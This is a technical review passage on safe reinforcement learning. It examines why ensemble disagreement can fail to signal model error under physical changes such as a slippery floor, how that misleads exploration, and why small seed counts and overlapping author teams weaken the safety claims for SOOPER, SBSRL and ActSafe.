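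In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) compared the disagreement among three networks with their physical error in a simulation where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. They trained the networks to predict how the output of a fixed image encoder would change, then converted the predictions into block positions. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 fifteen steps ahead, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 no relation.

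They then changed the environment during a run and measured the effect on predictions one step ahead. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of its value in an identical run without the change.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| Higher friction | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Sudden shove, first affected step | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | not a physical change | 1.13 |

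An alarm based on disagreement among the networks would have gone off in 2 percent of runs on the slippery floor, compared with 5 percent when nothing had changed. The networks hardly used the block's past motion, which would show a change in friction. Removing it from their inputs changed the prediction error by only a few percent. Khan and Šiljak therefore doubt that a more varied ensemble would help.

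The study covers one task and three networks, trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the published model they imitated. The published model also ignored the block's motion, so short training can't be the whole explanation. In its image-based test, SOOPER also predicts the output of a pretrained encoder, and it might have the same weakness.

A Gaussian process would not necessarily do better on a slippery floor. Its σ does not depend on the observed outcomes, so it would stay low in familiar places after the floor changed. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming the dynamics never change. In SOOPER's transfer tests, much of the protection came from the prior policies. Wendl and colleagues trained these policies in simulators with varied physical properties and penalized actions whose outcomes differed between simulators. That disagreement does reflect uncertainty about friction or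 motor strength.

### How a poor ensemble misleads exploration

Suppose a delivery robot has never driven down a side aisle, but all five networks wrongly predict that it looks and behaves like the main one. Because the networks agree, ActSafe's uncertainty estimate for the aisle is low, so it explores elsewhere and adds almost nothing to the aisle's predicted cost. If the task later leads there, the safety check may approve a dangerous route.

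SBSRL could also stop exploring too early if the networks make the same mistakes, because then no safe policy may meet its minimum uncertainty.

Too much disagreement wastes samples instead. If unusual lighting makes the networks disagree, the agent may keep returning to a brightly lit corner whose physics it has already learned. SBSRL could meet its minimum there without learning anything useful about the task.

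Comparing predictions with what happened can reveal some of these errors. In Khan and Šiljak's test, the difference between predicted and observed encoder output roughly doubled on the slippery floor, while disagreement fell. But the robot can measure this difference only after it has acted. It can then be more careful on the next step, but it can't use the difference to certify a new policy in advance.

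### Small samples and a lack of independent tests

The number of seeds limits how much safety these tests can establish. If all five runs of an algorithm are safe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the probability of an unsafe run is still 45 percent. With three safe runs, as in SBSRL's race-car trial, the bound is 63 percent. With 25 independent safe runs it would be 11 percent, but SBSRL's 25 simulated runs per task came from only five offline starting points.

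The hardware experiments also used only one small car on a closed track, where hitting a tyre does little damage. The humanoids and four-legged robots were simulated.

The three methods come from overlapping teams at ETH Zurich, with Yarden As and Andreas Krause on all three papers. In the comparison with SOOPER, SBSRL met the budget in every episode and earned more reward than the other safe methods. Four of SOOPER's six authors also co-wrote the SBSRL paper, so the team knew how to run SOOPER properly, but the test wasn't independent. SOOPER's performance also depends heavily on its prior policy, which in this test had to come from SBSRL's offline training. None of the three papers includes a test of all three methods on the same task with the same kind of model.

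Independent benchmarks have begun to measure safety during training. *CRAX* (2026) reports how far four standard algorithms, none of which uses uncertainty sampling, exceeded the cost budget while they learned. P3O learned fastest on average but had the most violations on seven of eight tasks. On a running-humanoid task, all four algorithms met the budget at the end, but three had exceeded it during training, which a comparison of the final policies alone would have missed.
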